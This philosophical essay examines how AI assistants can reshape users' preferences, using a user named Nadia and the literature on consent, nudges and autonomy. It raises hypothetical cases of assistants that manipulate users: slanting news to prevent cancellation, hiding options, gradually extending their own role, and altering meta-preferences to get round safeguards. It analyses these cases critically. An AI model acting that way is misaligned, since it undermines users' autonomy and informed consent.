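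Other philosophers stress that people can exercise autonomy by giving up control. Dworkin argued that someone who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army isn't less autonomous for that reason alone. People often limit their own options for good reasons, as when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. Colburn mentions an extreme case, suggested by a referee, in which a person who has failed to change his own character hands himself over to an expert in covert preference change. He chooses to have the expert change him but doesn't know what methods the expert will use. Nadia could likewise tell her assistant to cure her of worrying about holidays without explaining how, and it would be strange to say that she hadn't decided for herself.

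If Nadia had done that, she would have intended her present indifference. In fact, she asked for help with bookings and lost her interest in planning along the way. Elster's essay in Sen and Williams describes a similar risk in marriage. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Years later, they may want to stay only because leaving is hard, so the barrier produces the preference it was meant to protect. Nadia chose to delegate because she valued her free time more than planning. This raises the question of whether, in making that choice, she also consented to losing her wish to decide.

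## Whether consent given after the change still counts

Consent permits acts that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon who operates without consent commits assault, and a neighbour who takes someone's car without it commits theft. Nadia's consent likewise allows her assistant to spend her money on hotels.

Consent usually has this effect only if the person can understand the decision, knows what they are agreeing to, including the main risks, and is not being forced or manipulated. When Nadia signed up, she was a competent adult, she had read the terms and nobody had pressured her. But she agreed to have an assistant book her trips, and never agreed to let it change what she wants. Surgeons have to explain an operation's serious side effects before a patient agrees to it, but nobody warned Nadia that she might stop caring about planning. The company may not have known, since nobody has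 run the experiments that would show it.

### Before, during and after

The company could ask for Nadia's consent at three points.

| When she gives it | What she knows | How far the assistant has shaped her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before delegating (prior) | Little about how the assistant will affect her | Not at all |
| While delegating (ongoing) | What it has done so far | Partly, and perhaps more each year |
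| After it has affected her (retrospective) | What it did, if someone shows her | Possibly a great deal |

As Nadia learns more, her answers also become less independent, so she may never be both fully informed and uninfluenced. Ongoing consent still has a clear use, because in the third year she can permit or stop the fourth year's bookings.

Consent given after an act can't permit it. A patient may be grateful for an operation she never agreed to, and may decide not to sue, but the surgeon still acted without her permission. The law does allow a principal to ratify what an agent did without authority, though generally only if the principal knows the important facts. For Nadia, those facts would include how the assistant had changed her.

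Her approval could also be evidence that the arrangement was good for her. She might be right that the mountain holidays suited her even if nobody had permission to change her tastes. The strength of this evidence depends on whether she would have complained if the arrangement had been bad for her.

Often it makes no difference when consent is given. If Nadia would have agreed at the start with full knowledge, and is still glad, she has no obvious complaint. If she agreed at the start and now objects, she can stop. The hard case is when she would have refused at the start but now approves.

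### Approval that an intervention produces

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. They argued that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) considers how this standard applies when a nudge also changes people's judgment. In one example, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap, basic health insurance plan, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the default were an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would prefer that one. She approves of whichever plan she starts with, so her approval can't be used to choose the default.

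Nadia and her twin, whose assistants booked mountains and beaches, are in the same position. The problem is more serious if approval is supposed to justify what an assistant did:

1. Suppose that a person's later approval is enough to justify an intervention.
2. Some interventions reliably produce approval of themselves, whether or not they are good for the person.
3. Anyone who carries out such an intervention can therefore expect the approval that would justify it.
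4. So any intervention that reliably produces approval is justified, even if the person would have fought to prevent it.

Few people would accept the conclusion. Sunstein himself mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. Mary's case makes the second step plausible, so we should reject the first.

Sugden's reply to Sunstein, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), makes a closely related point about another of Sunstein's examples. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation and will agree to whichever option his doctor presents as safer. His view of what would make him better off depends on how the doctor presents the facts, so it can't determine how the doctor should present them.

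Approval still has some value as evidence. Sunstein points out that his standard rules out any nudge that people dislike afterwards. Objections may be much more informative than approval. Suppose half of all assistants are good for their users and half are bad, and 95% of users approve of the good ones. Because users' tastes adapt, 90% also approve of the bad ones. Learning that Nadia approves would then raise the chance that her assistant is good from 50% to only 51%, while learning that she objects would lower it to 33%.

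Kanwal and Tran include later approval, judged by the preferences a person ends up with, among their conditions for an acceptable AI system. That condition alone would be open to the circularity argument, but they combine it with others, including limits on how much the system may change the person and a requirement that it not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.

When a nudge creates the preference, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they must make an active choice. Sugden doubts that this will work because he thinks it assumes that people have stable "latent" preferences underneath their mistakes, and he finds no good psychological basis for that. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects that people construct many preferences at the moment of choice, so there may be no mistake-free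 version to discover. Researchers could still measure Nadia's stress, savings and friendships without settling which holidays she "really" prefers, but they would find it harder to decide how much weight to give to her planning her own life.

Sugden also warns against assuming that approval is stable. Shortly before his operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. Someone could test Nadia's approval similarly by showing her the strongest argument for planning her own trips. If she changed her mind, that would mean her approval had depended on hearing only one side.

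### Replies to the circularity argument

To justify the first step, the company would need a reason that didn't depend on Nadia liking the result. Every preference has causes, and hers may be no worse for having come from software, as the company might say, but that isn't such a reason. Parents who teach a child to love music don't have to rely on the grown child's gratitude, because they can say that children have to grow up liking something and that music enriches a life. Nadia was already an adult with her own tastes, so the company could also have asked her first.

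A second defence is that no arrangement is neutral. An assistant has to list hotels in some order, and any order might affect what Nadia comes to like. Sunstein has argued on similar grounds that nudges are inevitable. Koralus (2025) disagrees in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, arguing that many choices come out about the same however someone presents them, and that some effects of presentation weaken with experience. He also compares the design of choices to urban planning. Every city has a layout, but nobody planned the layouts of many old cities, so planning isn't inevitable. He accepts that some defaults have to stay, because people can't attend to every decision.

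Even if every order has some effect, some are easier to defend than others. An assistant that sorts hotels by price may influence Nadia's tastes, but one that sorts them to discourage her from comparing hotels is deliberately trying to influence her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that designers have to choose a baseline, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software. Researchers could try several baselines. If Nadia's wish to decide fell by 3 points compared with people who plan alone and by 2.5 compared with people who use a human travel agent, the choice of baseline would hardly matter. If there were no difference between her and the people who use a travel agent, the cause would probably be delegation in general rather than AI in particular.

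The charge of paternalism is more serious, because Nadia is a contented adult and nobody should lightly overrule her. But someone can deny that her approval justifies what the company did and still let her keep her assistant. A regulator, for example, could fine the company for slanting her news without ending the service.

The company may itself have been paternalistic if it changed Nadia for her own good without asking her. Sunstein accepts a mild paternalism about the means people use to reach their goals. He gives satellite navigation as an example, since it is meant to choose a better route than the driver would. Sugden replies that, on this definition, people who hire a mechanic or a chef are also accepting paternalism, and the word loses its meaning. Whether or not satellite navigation is paternalistic, it helps drivers reach the destination they chose, while an assistant that changes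 Nadia's tastes changes her goals.

### People who want to be changed

Some changes of preference are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit if a recommender gradually changed his taste. They criticise several proposed remedies for manipulation, including Carroll and colleagues' penalty, because these treat a welcome change much like an unwelcome one.

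People also care about how their preferences change. Nadia might be happy to learn to love hiking by trying it, but object if she came to love it because her assistant hid every beach hotel. Ashton and Franklin call this kind of preference a preference-change preference. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would affect a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers. The recommender could also tell users what tastes it has inferred, so they could reject any based on a few odd choices.

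This suggests a more useful kind of prior consent. Nadia could tell her assistant at the start that it may encourage her to like mountains but should warn her if she seems to be losing interest in planning. If she later came to love mountains through trips she had agreed to try, she would have little reason to complain that she hadn't been asked.

It is unclear how many people want this sort of help. In an informal survey of about 200 people, Sunstein found that 70% believed they had some problem with self-control. Sugden objects that the question included even small problems and opened by telling people that many others had them. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked a gambler's account for a while. It locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users.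 Saying that one has a problem is clearly much easier than pressing the button, but neither figure shows how many people would let an assistant change their tastes.

Asking permission would also require the assistant to forecast its own effects, which nobody can yet do reliably. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around the safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences first. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to shift. Nadia's wish to be changed therefore counts most if she expressed it before the assistant had much influence on her and it covers the change that took place.

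Telling people what is happening isn't enough either. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. A possible example is the investors who noticed that an AI system had tailored its arguments to them but still moved towards its ranking.

### Choosing for a changed self

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied decisions that change the person who makes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences or goals. People can't know beforehand what the experience will be like or how their future selves will judge it, so they can't give fully informed consent in advance.

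Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that Sunstein's standard gives no single answer in these cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Evidence about welfare might settle the matter, but they see serious questions about whether such different outcomes can be compared.

Letting an assistant plan holidays is unlikely to transform anyone, but letting it guide one's work, friendships and medical care for twenty years might. Most people realise that having a child will change them, whereas a series of small conveniences could transform Nadia without her expecting it. Paul suggests that people can reasonably choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That reason applies better to having a child than to delegating hotel bookings to save time.

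In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Nadia gives a weight of *w* to her original tastes and the rest to her tastes at the time of each holiday. Using the earlier figures, ten mountain holidays score

5.0*w* + 8.6(1 − *w*)

while ten beach holidays score 6.0 for any *w*. Beaches win only if *w* is above about 0.72, so her original tastes need nearly three-quarters of the weight to prevail. Nadia might reasonably choose a lower weight and go to the mountains. But Pettigrew's method is for people making their own decisions. If her assistant chose the weights, or influenced how she chose them, the method would give her little protection.

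John Stuart Mill thought that some prior consent should not bind a person. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because we respect people's voluntary choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end it. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he also argued that although people are usually the best judges of their own interests, this is a weak reason for holding them to an irrevocable decision about the distant future that they made before they had any experience of what they were choosing.

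Nadia's situation is far from slavery, since she can cancel whenever she likes. Mill's arguments support a rule that no agreement may remove her right to stop, and her assistant already follows that rule.

Mill's emphasis on experience doesn't clearly favour the later Nadia over the Nadia who signed up, because neither has recent experience of both planning trips and delegating them. The later Nadia has lived with the assistant but hasn't planned a trip for five years. When she signed up, she knew planning well but had never delegated it.

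Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, asks how a personalised AI adviser should respond when its user's values seem to change. It could "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user values now. Suppose the user set out to be a vegetarian and now denies having that aim. The adviser may have misunderstood him, he may have changed his mind, or he may be making excuses for eating a steak. An adviser that always drops anchor will ignore real changes of mind, while one that always chases the horizon will accept every excuse.

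Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together, each giving reasons the other can challenge. An adviser could remind Nadia that she used to call planning half the fun, and ask what has changed. She may have a good answer, such as that she now has a baby and no free evenings. If she doesn't know, she might want to find out.

### Many small steps

Lang wants the adviser to demand more justification for an abrupt, significant and poorly explained change than for a minor one. That is sensible for a single change, but a long series of minor changes could each be accepted with little justification. He recognises that values can shift so gradually that people don't notice until something draws their attention to the change.

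Suppose Nadia's assistant proposes one extension of its role each month for a year. The first lets it choose her seat on the plane. The sixth lets it choose the destination, and the twelfth lets it decide when she takes time off and whom she travels with. At any point, Nadia accepts up to three extensions beyond the arrangement she is used to. She therefore approves each extension before it happens and still approves of it afterwards. But at the start of the year, she would have rejected the fourth extension and every later one.

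Nadia's twelve approvals don't add up to approval of the whole change. In December, she would also reject a sudden return to planning everything herself, because it is twelve extensions away. But if the assistant proposed removing one extension a month, she would approve every step back to where she began. Step-by-step approval would then justify the change in either direction, and the outcome would depend on which direction the assistant proposed.

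Von Weizsäcker's path of improvements avoids this because the person prefers each step and isn't just willing to accept it. But Nadia may accept an extension because it isn't worth arguing about.

The rejection in January doesn't settle the matter either. A nervous student might refuse to address 500 people but agree to address five, then twenty, and years later be delighted that she can speak to a full hall. But the student knew where the steps led and wanted to get there, whereas nobody described the twelfth extension to Nadia when asking her about the first.

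A limit on the total change would catch gradual shifts that a limit on each step misses. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both how quickly and how far a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline. In a simplified version, suppose Nadia's wish to decide would have stayed at 5 without the assistant but falls by 0.05 a month with it. A limit of 0.1 a month would never stop the fall, but a total limit of 1 point would stop it after 20 months. Instead of blocking further change at that point, the assistant could show Nadia what she used to decide for herself and ask whether she was happy with the whole change, not just the latest part.

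### What safeguards can detect

Four safeguards could help a principal whose approval has become hard to interpret, and each can detect something different.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations that lapse unless the user renews them | Arrangements that continue only because cancelling is a nuisance | Changed tastes and a weaker wish to decide |
| A period of resumed control before renewal | Interest that returns with practice, and skills that have decayed | Changes that last throughout the period |
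| An adviser independent of the delegate | Slanted information, missing options and one-sided arguments | Changes in the user, unless the adviser has an earlier record |
| Comparison with similar people who never delegated | Average changes that delegation caused, including slow ones | Whether one particular user has changed, and whether the change is bad |

Suppose Nadia's wish to decide, *v*, is 5, the assistant's advantage, *g*, is 3 and the difficulty of resuming, *c*, is 2.5. She leaves the decision with the assistant because *g* and *c* add up to 5.5, which is more than 5. If 2 points of *c* come from cancelling and undoing settings, letting the delegation lapse automatically reduces *c* to 0.5, and she takes the decision back because 5 is more than 3.5. If *v* has already fallen to 2, she renews the delegation. Frequent renewals could also become as automatic as clicking "approve"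 was for the testers of Anthropic's coding agent, so one careful review a year may work better than a monthly pop-up.

If Nadia planned some trips before renewing, *v* might recover from 2 to 4, which is enough for her to take the decision back. The Beijing students, who came to value uncensored news only after using it for a while, give some reason to expect this. The trial period has to be long enough for her to get past the frustration of being out of practice. A few weeks might be enough for meals, but holidays could take a year. Making everyone do this would be paternalistic, and a burden on people who delegate because planning exhausts them. Users could instead choose trial periods when they sign up, before the assistant has had a chance to influence their choice.

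An adviser is independent only if it earns nothing when Nadia renews. A second AI assistant built on the same model would be a poor choice, because it would probably favour many of the same options. Koralus wants AI systems to ask questions that help people inquire for themselves instead of steering them towards an answer. Such an adviser could ask Nadia what she would miss if she planned her own trips, and what she misses now. But if she consulted it every day, someone should check its influence on her too.

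Comparison with people who never delegated is the only one of the four that measures an induced preference shift. Nadia can't run this comparison herself, so a company, a university or a regulator would have to. They would need to assign people at random to use an assistant or go without one, and to start soon, because if almost everyone comes to use an assistant, almost nobody will be left for the comparison group.

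### Developers' standards and the law

*Claude’s Constitution* is Anthropic's description of how its assistant, Claude, should behave. As of June 2026, it defined acceptable reliance as the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Reliance is less acceptable if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

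This is a better test than satisfaction, but the passage doesn't specify when the person should reflect. When Nadia signed up, she might have rejected the reliance she now endorses. She also never told the assistant that she wanted to remain good at planning, because it didn't occur to her that she might lose the skill. Claude could perhaps infer a problem from years of records, but a single hotel request would give it no evidence of one. Anthropic also cautions that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

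OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour that covers, among other things, how models should respect users' freedom. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), since updated, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". That would plainly cover a company that used a model to slant Nadia's news so that she wouldn't cancel. It is much less clear that the promise covers an assistant that did exactly what she asked while her interest in planning faded. The promise concerns what people use the models for, and nobody used the assistant to weaken her autonomy.

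Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation.

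The article covers systems that cause the distortion even if the provider didn't intend it. Nadia's ordinary case still falls outside the ban, because her assistant made honest suggestions openly and she could make an informed decision about each one. If it had slanted her news, a regulator might be able to show deception, but would still have to prove that she suffered significant harm, even though she enjoys her holidays and says she is happy with the service.
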